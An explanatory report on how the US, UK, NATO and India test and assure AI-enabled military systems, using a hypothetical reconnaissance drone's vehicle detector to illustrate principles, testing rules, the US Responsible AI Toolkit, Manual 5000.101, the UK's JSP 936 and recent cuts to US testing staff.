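# What defence ministries test before they call an AI system trustworthy

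## Trustworthiness principles and the basic terms of testing

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, plan supplies, steer uncrewed vehicles and draft documents. Before fielding such a system, a defence ministry must decide whether its people can rely on it, and in what conditions. The United States, the United Kingdom, NATO and India have each published a short list of principles to guide that decision. US defence officials counted 378 uses of AI across their department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress.

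A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone is awaiting approval. Its camera feeds an object detector, which is software that draws a box around anything it classifies as a military vehicle. An operator on the ground sees the boxes. The manufacturer reports that the detector finds 93 of every 100 vehicles.

The ministry can conclude very little from the figure of 93. It would also have to know where those hundred vehicles stood, in what weather, and how many tractors and buses the software marked with a box as well. It would need to know how the software performs over snow if its training pictures came from a desert, whether an enemy can hide a tank with a patch of paint, and whether operators notice the misses. Next month's software update may behave differently from the version on trial. Someone must also be accountable for what follows when a commander acts on a wrong box. The UK Ministry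 of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, lists software of this kind as its first example of what it covers.

### The terms

The drone is an AI-enabled system, meaning a weapon, vehicle, sensor or software service in which a machine-learned component performs part of the task. In machine learning, developers start with a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. They show it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs are right, so the developers do not write out the procedure themselves.

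Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging it against criteria. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes a test, which checks a single function against a pass or fail criterion, from an evaluation, which combines many tests with experimental use into an overall judgement. For example, flying a drone over twenty parked trucks and counting how many it detects is a test, while deciding after a season of flights whether a reconnaissance unit should have the drone is an evaluation.

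Developmental testing takes place while engineers design and build the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specifications. Operational testing has real users work with the system under realistic conditions, to see whether it works for its mission. A detector can do well in developmental testing and badly in operational testing, for instance because a tired operator with three other screens to watch has stopped looking at its detections.

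Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the user's needs. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses a hypothetical chemical-agent alarm to show how much the two can differ. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detection, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and false alarms will multiply. The device could then meet its specification and still be useless on a real mission. Similarly, a drone contract that rewarded only detection could produce a detector that puts boxes around everything.

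Assurance is evidence arranged into an argument that justifies a stated level of confidence. Dstl distinguishes evidence about the product, such as test results and service records, from evidence about the process, such as how the developer collected data and whether staff followed their own procedures. An assurance case usually contains both. It should also include some failures, because a lack of negative evidence suggests that nobody looked hard enough. Assurance does not guarantee anything, and the amount a ministry needs grows with the consequences of failure and with exposure. A handful of drones flown for a week need less assurance than thousands flown for years. Certification, a narrower term, is a formal decision by a named authority that a system meets a set standard.

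All of these judgements hold only within an operating domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system and an authority approved it. JSP 936 calls this the "operational design domain". The drone's domain might be daylight flight below 500 metres over open country without snow. The UK Ministry of Defence states that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside this domain or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or vehicle, its staff must identify the "military delta" (the difference between the conditions the maker planned for and those of military use) and test for any loss of performance.

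### Four lists of principles

The US Secretary of Defense adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* sets them out in full. JSP 936 repeats five principles that the UK ministry published in a 2022 policy paper. NATO included six in its AI strategy. India's armed forces received theirs in October 2024 as part of a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). IndiaAI, a government portal, lists the framework's five headings in its account of the launch.

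| Subject | United States | United Kingdom | NATO | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability and robustness |
| Safety and security | Part of "reliable" | Security is part of "reliability" | Part of "reliability" | Safety and security |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Understanding | Explainability and traceability | Transparency |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation | Fairness |
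| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | – |
| Human control and shutdown | Governable | Control is part of "responsibility" | Governability | – |
| Effects on people | – | Human-centricity | – | – |
| Compliance with law | – | – | Lawfulness | – |
| Privacy | – | – | – | Privacy |

All four lists cover performance, security, understanding and bias. The American and British texts treat legal duties as already binding and build their principles on top of them, so the gaps on law matter less than they seem to. India's list differs in that none of its five headings mentions human responsibility or human control, an omission that bears on weapons.

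The terms that the principles share cause more trouble than the terms some of them lack, because the shared terms differ in meaning. In the American principle, "reliable" covers safety, security and effectiveness, all subject to testing within "explicit, well-defined uses". NATO's version is nearly identical but replaces effectiveness with "robustness". The UK ministry splits its principle into reliable, robust and secure, and uses "reliable" to mean only that behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria.

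"Robust" has at least three meanings. The Department of Defense notes that some technical communities use it for insensitivity to small changes in input, and others for worst-case performance that is still acceptable. The UK ministry uses it for an appropriate response to inputs outside the intended design. A drone's vehicle detector is robust in the first sense if it draws the same boxes after testers add a little noise to the picture. It fails in the second sense if it misses every vehicle under a camouflage net. In the British sense, it is robust if it fails safely over snow that its designers never planned for, say by warning the operator. A supplier could truthfully call the detector robust if it met any one of these definitions. It helps to distinguish reliability, which is how often the system performs correctly inside its operating domain, given with a level of statistical confidence,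 from robustness, which is how well performance holds when inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or hostile.

"Traceable" has two meanings as well. Under the American principle, the relevant personnel should understand the technology and how developers built it, with auditable methods and data sources. Software engineers use the same word for the link between a requirement and the code that fulfils it. The British "understanding" is close to the American principle, but the UK Ministry of Defence concedes that explaining an individual decision of a machine-learned system can be difficult or impossible. It therefore relies on testing so that risk owners at least know the system's overall performance and risk.

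NATO's discussion of bias mentions gender, ethnicity and personal attributes, which are more relevant to personnel software than to a vehicle detector, where the problem is a skewed data set. JSP 936 also covers skewed data, noting that rare classes may need more than their natural share of the training data. In the United States, it is unclear whether avoiding bias is still one of the principles. The 2025 guidebook lists four ethical principles and omits "equitable", but it then mentions "the other four" besides "responsible", explains only three, and still includes the avoidance of unwanted bias among the principles in its glossary. "Equitable" appears to have been deleted late, though the department gives no reason.

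The meaning of "Responsible AI", the American umbrella term for putting the principles into practice, has changed too. The Department of War (2026), the US administration's new name for the Department of Defense, used the phrase in its January strategy memorandum as the heading for a demand for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. The memorandum does not mention or repeal the five principles, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But the memorandum also directs officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its orders, so the older meaning may not last.

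### Why machine learning is hard to test

Nobody tests AI systems or ordinary software on every possible input. The number of possible 640-by-640-pixel colour images, for example, has almost three million digits. Testers instead measure at chosen points and assume that the system behaves similarly between them. Suppose the detection rate can change by at most *L* percentage points per metre of altitude, and testers fly at altitudes *h* metres apart. The rate at any altitude between two flights is then within *L* × *h*/2 percentage points of the rate at the nearest tested altitude. If *L* is 0.1 and the flights are 100 metres apart in altitude, the largest possible difference is 5 percentage points. The method depends on *L* being known and modest.

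For many machine-learned components it is neither. The Department of Defense gives five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing no longer works for them:

- Outputs are unpredictable in practice. Errors often follow no known statistical distribution and do not taper off smoothly at the edge of a well-marked envelope.
- Very small changes in input can flip the output. This also spoils repetition, since no second flight delivers exactly the same pixels to the detector.
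- Some models are complex and opaque. A tester cannot find the weak spots by reading the parameters, because these generally have no straightforward meaning.
- The parameter spaces have very many dimensions. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters.
- Outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data, so a gap in the pictures (no trucks under snow, say) can become a gap in the detector.

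Developers also change these systems quickly, and test results age with every change.

An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but test pilots can use physics to predict where this will happen. For most machine learning systems, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly, and unacceptable results can occur at scattered points throughout the operating range. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst case with tests in which each result determines the next input. Standard test designs tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

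The difficulty applies to machine learning rather than to AI in general, and the guidebook treats expert systems and other hand-written rules as "just software". Even for machine learning, formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program can do, sometimes yield a bound on a trained model's worst error. In early 2025 the department still regarded their use on machine learning as largely a research area.

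JSP 936 raises another problem, which more test flights would not solve. In conventional software, engineers break a system-level requirement ("find armoured vehicles by day") into high-level software requirements, which state what the program should do, and then into low-level requirements, which state how. Each low-level requirement leads to a piece of code and a test, and an auditor can trace the chain in both directions. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that with machine learning, this chain often breaks at the low level. No engineer writes down how to recognise a tank. Training sets the model's numerical parameters instead, which makes it hard to show that the software meets the higher-level requirement. Dstl made a similar point three years earlier, that the individual pieces of evidence connect less well than they do for traditional systems.

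The UK Ministry of Defence has developers show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. This demonstration depends heavily on the data, which serves as a specification. The ministry's policy, JSP 936, forbids the use of AI where the remaining uncertainty is too great.

### Tested, documented, stated only

The amount of evidence behind a principle can vary widely, and a three-grade scale shows the differences. A property is *tested* if somebody measures it. It is *documented* if a form or a written argument covers it. It is *stated only* if a ministry names it as a goal but no published method supports it.

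The drone's detection rate is a tested property. Evaluators run the detector on labelled pictures not used in its training and calculate the share of real vehicles it finds, called recall. The number may be unrepresentative, but another team can check it by repeating the test, and could get a different answer.

Traceability in the American sense consists mostly of documentation. The guidebook recommends model cards, short papers in which developers describe a model's type, intended uses and known shortcomings, and data cards, which do the same for the training data. A careful card can help a tester look for weak spots, but it is the developer's own account, and a detector with an excellent card can still fail to detect tanks.

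*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) provides an example of the lowest grade, "stated only". GAO asked ten defence components about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no project requirement matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the six priorities through which it implements its ethical principles. As far as requirements go, the tenets were stated only for those four projects. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected projects out of several hundred cannot yield a rate for the whole department, but they do show that the department can adopt a principle that does not appear in a project's requirements. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR article on the same audit, that officials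 themselves say projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines.

The grade depends as much on the ministry as on the principle. American personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but the guidebook treats accountability for using a system as outside the testers' job. It also says that quantifiable metrics for the ethical principles are not well established. In the UK, responsibility at least reaches the second grade, because the boards of the main defence organisations must sign a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

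### Certificates for parts, none for the whole

None of the four texts provides for a general certificate that an AI-enabled system is trustworthy. The nearest American equivalents are separate certifications for safety, cybersecurity, interoperability with other forces' equipment and, depending on the platform, airworthiness. Autonomous weapons need a separate approval under Directive 3000.09. In February 2025 the Department of Defense said government policy was moving towards something like a certification for responsible AI. In the meantime it had the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessment aids. In January 2026 the Department of War listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials should remove "blockers", and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

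The UK Ministry of Defence declines to publish a list of compliant systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is. It approves projects individually, and those with greater ethical risk need approval from more senior staff. NATO's reliability principle refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", but in November 2024 a NATO board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. Officials presented India's ETAI as a risk-based assessment framework with criteria for evaluators and measures for developers, and IndiaAI does not mention a certificate in its account of the framework.

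An American version of the drone would thus need a safety finding, a cybersecurity authorisation and an airworthiness approval from different authorities. The detector inside it would also need accreditation, because Department policy requires officials to accredit both the model and the data behind it for a specific intended use. Retraining the model or putting it to a new use raises the question of whether that accreditation still holds.

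## United States: the Responsible AI Toolkit and the test offices

An American team that builds the drone's vehicle detector deals with two separate processes that connect at only a few points. One is the Responsible AI Toolkit, a long questionnaire about risk that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes. The other is testing. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering covers developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) covers operational testing.

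### The Toolkit and its six activities

CDAO released the Toolkit in November 2023, under a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work for putting the five ethical principles into practice. The *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes it as the cornerstone of that plan, but also as a "Minimum Viable Product", the software industry's term for a first version just good enough to use. CDAO drew on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, and on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

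The main component is the SHIELD assessment, a set of questions in six groups that roughly follow the life of a project. For the drone, the six activities might go like this:

1. Set Foundations: the team lists the laws, policies and principles that apply, thinks through possible harms, and writes its worries down as Statements of Concern. One might be that the detector will put boxes around school buses.
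2. Hone Operationalizations: the team picks a way to check each concern, such as the share of buses in a labelled set of pictures that receive a box.
3. Improve & Innovate: developers try a remedy, perhaps more pictures of buses in the training data.
4. Evaluate Progress: they measure again and compare the result with the old one.
5. Log for Traceability: the team checks that its documentation is complete and records lessons for other projects.
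6. Detect via Continuous Monitoring: after fielding, somebody watches for falling performance.

The Statements of Concern connect these activities. According to CDAO's *Appendix 4. Statements of Concern Worksheet*, a statement can be as short as one or two sentences and can describe an opportunity as well as a risk. One sample in CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* deals with the accidental disclosure of sensitive data about individuals. It proposes privacy-monitoring software as the measurement, and remedies that include encryption and limits on storing data on personal devices. It leaves the project team to decide how much risk of disclosure is acceptable.

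A team can use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) to find its concerns. Johnson and Hanna (2024) explain its parts in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*; Johnson was the Toolkit's chief architect. Teams look for risks under six headings (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability), then work through a second list, which runs from data and infrastructure to model operations. They rate each risk by its likelihood and its consequence. Where AI systems feed one another, the rating also depends on how heavily they rely on each other. For example, a box mistakenly drawn around a bus is a small problem if an analyst looks at every picture, but a much larger one if a second program plans artillery fire from the boxes.

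The Toolkit also tags each item with roles, such as mission commander, programme manager, data steward and AI test specialist. A matrix shows who does the work, who gives final approval, who helps, who must be consulted and who only needs to be told the result. On a small team one person may hold several roles, so the person who answers a question may also approve the answer.

Most of the questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* are sensible. They include "How will errors be detected?", "How will user understanding be measured?" and "Is there a process for system rollback and/or stoppage?" A drone team that has no answer to the last one cannot withdraw a bad update. But a team can answer "yes" to that question without showing that the rollback works or how long it takes.

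Some questions are labelled "GATE", which means the team should settle them before moving to the next stage. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* explains that projects may need to define the measures and thresholds for these gates themselves, because they know their own field best. This is reasonable, since no single error rate could suit both a vehicle detector and a supply planner, but it also means that how strict a gate is depends on the project.

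The questions link to software that can help answer them. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 open-source tools, which the office offers as examples and does not endorse. Staff still need the usual approval before they install one, and CDAO expected to replace many with tools of its own. For the principle "governable", it suggests tools that estimate how uncertain a model is about a picture, or how much the picture differs from the training data. The Toolkit comes closest to testing here, but the developers choose whether to run a tool and on which data.

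### What the team hands in

At the end, the team can export its answers as a PDF or as a JSON file, a plain-text format that other software can read, as CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* explains on its opening page. No office is bound to receive the file. CDAO calls the Toolkit "a voluntary document and process" without legal or policy authority of its own, and suggests several possible readers:

- lawyers who review the project
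- officials who grant an authority to operate, which is permission to run software on military networks
- reviewers of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, who need to see plans for consistency with the ethical principles

CDAO also recommends the paperwork because it lets the owners of a project under scrutiny quickly show due diligence and return to their mission. Though the team may well have been diligent, a file it compiled partly to satisfy critics is weaker evidence than a measurement by someone outside the team. On the three-grade scale, most of the Toolkit's output is "documented" rather than "tested".

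Late in the questionnaire, at the integration and deployment stage, CDAO asks the team, "Has operational testing been performed to see whether the system works" in its operational setting and on the operational hardware? Separate testers have to carry out that testing.

### Four frameworks and a guidebook

CDAO does write advice for those testers. In May 2024, CDAO (2024) released four test frameworks, each for a different level of the system. Applied to the drone, they divide the work as follows:

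| Framework | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Model | The detector alone: its data, its bias, its resilience and any drift |
| Human-systems integration | Whether operators trust the boxes too much or too little, and how much attention the screen demands |
| Systems integration | Whether the detector still works on the drone's own computer, over its radio link and with other equipment |
| Operational | Whether a reconnaissance unit does its job with the drone in realistic conditions |

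The division is useful because success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A detector that finds 93 per cent of vehicles on a laboratory workstation may find fewer once engineers have compressed it to fit the drone's small processor. CDAO presented the frameworks as a first step and promised more technical guidebooks and "codebooks".

A different office, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, issued the developmental test guidebook in February 2025. It covers how machine-learned components fail in much more detail than the Toolkit does, but it is advisory. Webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), an information centre that serves the Department of Defense, separate test documents into instructions and manuals, which set out what the department requires, and guidebooks, which explain to practitioners how to do it. The slides list a new instruction on developmental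 testing as a future document. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems.

### Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the binding text on operational testing. It took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as its parent document, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual also covers live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, how much damage it does.

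The manual binds every part of the department, including the military departments and defence agencies. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys through any of its acquisition pathways, as well as special cases such as missile defence. It also covers highly classified programmes. It does not directly bind contractors, so testers are to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's models and data. A small tool that a unit writes for its own use may well fall outside the manual, although the Toolkit covers such projects.

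The manual's technical scope has a large gap. It concentrates on supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone's detector but not a language model that turns the detections into a written report.

The manual mixes "must", "will", "should" and "may". These are the main duties that carry a "must":

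| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Programme manager | Give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications; set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding |
| Operational test agency | Define how much testing is enough; use test data that played no part in training |
| Live-fire testers | Include attacks on the AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs that deceive the model |
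| Whoever writes the test strategy | Include model cards, data cards, metrics, a plan for evaluating operator and machine together, and a monitoring plan |
| Both kinds of test organisation | Withhold the independent test data; record unexpected outcomes; make timely detection of data drift possible |

The duty to withhold data probably matters most. Developers and testers share one test set so that they measure the model the same way. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see and that has no pictures in common with the other sets. Its pictures should represent real operations and include some unlike anything in the training data. Without this set, a manufacturer could adjust the detector until it did well on the pictures used to decide its approval.

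Under the manual, testers *must* evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its operator, but they *may* also test it alone. This suits operational testing, which focuses on the mission. The manual sets no pass mark. Each programme's own requirements determine the level of performance needed, and if these are weak, a thorough test may only confirm that the drone meets a weak standard.

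The manual also treats all five ethical principles as things to evaluate, including "equitable", which the guidebook dropped two months later. It requires the test strategy to "document and demonstrate alignment" with them and refers the reader to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details, so a voluntary questionnaire has become the reference for a mandatory duty. But the Toolkit leaves the metrics to the project, and CDAO promised only that future versions would suggest benchmarks and test metrics. Each document relies on the other for principles such as "responsible" and "equitable", and neither sets a threshold for them.

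How strictly the manual is applied depends heavily on whether a programme is on DOT&E's oversight list. For listed programmes, DOT&E approves exceptions to the manual and helps review test plans. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment enforces the manual where that office decides whether a programme may proceed. The duties also apply to the remaining programmes, but there the judgement rests largely with the service that wants the system.

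### The assurance framework of 2025

Even a programme that follows every rule ends up with separate results, and a fault can slip between reviews. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot. A cybersecurity team checks its software for familiar weaknesses but doesn't consider doctored images. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that a doctored image could make the robot swerve. The robot passes both reviews with the vulnerability still in place. The paper, written by people from CDAO and two research organisations that work for the government, proposes bringing all the evidence into one argument.

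At the top of the argument is a general claim: within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. The developer divides this into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Part of the drone's argument could look like this:

- The detector finds at least 90 per cent of military vehicles over open country by day. Evidence: results on withheld pictures, and test flights.
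- Operators notice when the detector has failed. Evidence: a trial with reconnaissance crews.
- An enemy cannot easily hide a vehicle with a patch of paint. Evidence: none yet.

In a stack of separate reports the missing paint test would be easy to overlook. Here it is a claim with nothing beneath it.

The work has three phases. To *prepare* for assurance, the team describes the mission, the system, its expected use and its foreseeable misuse. It then writes the claims and decides what kinds of evidence will count and who will review them. Making these decisions before the tests makes it harder to pick only the favourable results.

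To *establish* assurance, the team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Reviewers then examine the argument, and the cycle repeats until the people named in the plan accept the top claim.

To maintain assurance, the team monitors the fielded system, collects operators' complaints and tracks software versions. Acceptance is conditional, because the team reassesses the system at regular intervals, after every major change and whenever an unforeseen risk appears.

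The framework's weak point is its definition of success. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in it and accept the argument. Developers set the criteria by which stakeholders express that confidence, and the framework does not prescribe a level of performance, a method of risk assessment or fixed roles. A persuasive team could therefore win acceptance with thin evidence. Kapusta and colleagues concede that practical use requires more detail, and they leave templates and examples to future work. They also expect the framework to save time because developers would no longer re-run tests for parallel offices. This saving is plausible, but they report no trial that demonstrated it.

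### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All these documents need people to apply them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to give up every function the law does not require and to cut its staff. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order also ended all contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

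Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which covers the same audit, gives 126 posts, 106 of them filled. Both give 30 after the cuts. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. The cyber assessment group had nine of its former ten posts, but the land warfare group had five of its former 19.

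The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left it because the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Coverage is lowest for the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that skips many of the traditional steps to field equipment sooner. A new drone with a learned detector might well take this pathway. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the list in February 2026, although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

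Outsiders can now see fewer test results. In August 2026, two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, protested that DOT&E had removed all public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical staff over the same period, according to DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's October 2026 audit. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts as of February 2026. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet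 from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit. Air Force officials told the auditors that, while building their own governance structure, they had trouble finding out what other parts of the department were doing.

The original Toolkit is probably no longer being developed. A September 2025 copy of its summary still listed a risk framework as due in fiscal year 2024. The Toolkit still has a function because Manual 5000.101 depends on it, but CDAO gives no count of completed assessments in either the guide or the summary. Its influence appears uneven, since the requirements of four of the ten projects matched none of the Responsible AI tenets.

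The AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed and orders the removal of "blockers" in testing and certification. It also directs officials to measure how new AI affects the mission. The board that can waive non-statutory requirements meets monthly, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Federal law protects operational testing of the largest programmes, but the AI-specific duties in Manual 5000.101, such as withholding test pictures from the developer, appear to be department policy only, so the board could presumably waive them.

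DefenseScoop quotes Hegseth as defining responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the law. Truthfulness is a sensible requirement for a chatbot, but it is less clear what it would mean for a vehicle detector, whose users need to know how often it is wrong and where.

### Faster fielding or thinner testing

Hegseth argued that DOT&E's extra functions were redundant and slowed delivery of the best systems to the troops, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Delay in war puts soldiers at risk, since those without the drone must scout by more dangerous means. Stanley (2026), the head of CDAO, went further, telling Congress in May that after the military's use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, the question was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users.

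Use in combat is valuable evidence, but it shows less than Stanley suggests. It can show that commanders find a system helpful and that it keeps running under pressure. It seldom reveals the error rate, because when a detector misses a vehicle, no box appears on the screen and nobody goes back to count the miss. Controlled tests are run largely to count these misses.

A better argument for change is that the old testing was inefficient. GAO compared the department's test policies with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed adapting test safety rules to uncrewed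 systems, whose failure poses a different risk to human life than a crewed aircraft's does. Adopting the leading practices or adapting the safety rules could bring the drone into service sooner without reducing what the ministry knows about it.

When Hegseth announced cuts to testing staff, former senior defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the cuts might speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. A year later, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined certain processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Some were responsible for programmes in fields they did not know, and there were gaps in expertise in subjects such as electronic warfare. Staff warned that weapons could reach the troops with undocumented shortcomings.

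That warning is a judgement by people whose office had shrunk, not a count of systems that failed in the field. Such a count would be hard to produce because the office that would normally record the failures has fewer staff. The efficiency argument does not support the cuts, because early and repeated testing needs testers who join a programme at the start and return for each new version. A detector that changes every month would need them more often than an aircraft that changes every few years.

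## United Kingdom: what JSP 936 requires and who signs

A British team with the same drone would work mainly from one document, JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers ethics, data, testing, purchasing and approval in about 40 pages, and it binds all the ministry's staff, from early research to disposal of the equipment. It also covers reinforcement learning and language models, which the American manual on operational testing leaves out.

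### Scope, "must" and "should"

The ministry describes AI only loosely because it considers a complete list futile. The main criterion is whether the software was developed or bought to meet a specific defence need. The directive therefore covers the drone's detector, a logistics planner and a language model for personnel work. It doesn't cover public search engines or predictive text on phones. It also exempts office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only where their output carries little risk. For example, an assistant is exempt when it drafts a canteen notice, but presumably not when it summarises reports for a commander who is choosing targets.

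The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff are to apply as far as they can. The drone team must demonstrate the detector's performance across its operating domain, including realistic edge cases. But evidence that this testing was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the domain the flights covered, is only a "should". The ministry requires confidence in proportion to the risk but sets no scale for that confidence, so the person who owns the risk decides whether a handful of flights is enough.

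The ministry accepts that some AI applications cannot meet every requirement, even those worded as "must", in which case the team must assess and manage the additional risk. The cover note goes further and describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that fall short should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, but the note sets no deadline. This makes a breach hard to identify, because a team that has skipped a compulsory demonstration and written a plan to catch up may be following the cover note's advice.

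### Rating the drone

At the start of a project, the team must seek legal advice, identify its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer and carry out an ethical risk assessment. The team uses the impact and likelihood of each risk to give the project one of five overall ratings, which determines who must approve it.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
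| Major | A body with oversight across defence, such as the joint requirements committee or the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Paragraph 88 ties the level of approval to the *residual* risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose the drone's boxes go to an artillery unit, and a wrong box around a school bus could kill children. Without safeguards, the team might rate that risk as severe. The team then requires an analyst to confirm every box against the raw picture. If this works, a wrong box will rarely lead to a strike, and the rating might fall to moderate. The Army itself could then approve the drone.

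The team makes this assessment before anyone has tested whether a tired analyst catches the errors. But if the team rated the risk without counting safeguards, almost anything near a weapon would go to the top of the ministry. The directive partly makes up for the early timing, because staff must repeat the assessment when a material change alters the risk and must manage risk throughout the project's life. A bad trial result ought therefore to push the rating back up.

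Under the ministry's policy, two uses of AI merit "special attention": kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as a strike, and novel and contentious applications. Project teams must refer these to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". The wording is unclear about whether every AI-enabled weapon goes to the unit or only those with a high risk rating. High ethical risk also triggers senior approval, which can mean a minister's, even when a project's cost is below the usual threshold.

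If the drone behaves outside acceptable limits after it has been approved and fielded, staff must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

### Part 2 and the Practitioner's Handbook

The approval levels for each risk rating are public, but the criteria for choosing a rating are harder to find. The ministry assigned those criteria to Part 2 of JSP 936, a volume of guidance that it expected to develop during 2024. In the meantime, it gave its staff preliminary versions of a risk framework, a template model card and a set of assurance questions. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for discussion cards that Dstl helped to create, lists the ethical risk assessment toolkit from Part 2 as unavailable to the general public.

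In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, published further guidance in its AI Practitioner's Handbook. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's process map, which sets out recommended activities, the evidence each one needs, and how to escalate problems from the development team to the senior officer. The handbook also contains templates for model cards and system cards. A system card for the drone would add what surrounds the detector, such as the drone's computer, the radio link and the analyst.

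Suppliers do not have to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer, though Whittaker expects many already have similar roles. When he wrote, the handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still in development. That content corresponds to the sections of JSP 936 that contain the risk rating and approval levels, so the handbook was least complete on how a team works out who signs.

Teams have some help with the rating. The Defence AI Centre has an assurance framework with a risk assessment process that follows the five ratings, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

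### The yearly statement

Unlike an approval, which covers one project, the annual Statement of AI Ethical Assurance covers a whole organisation. Each executive board sends its statement to the Second Permanent Secretary. The Army's statement would cover all its AI, including the drone, and might not include any detection rates.

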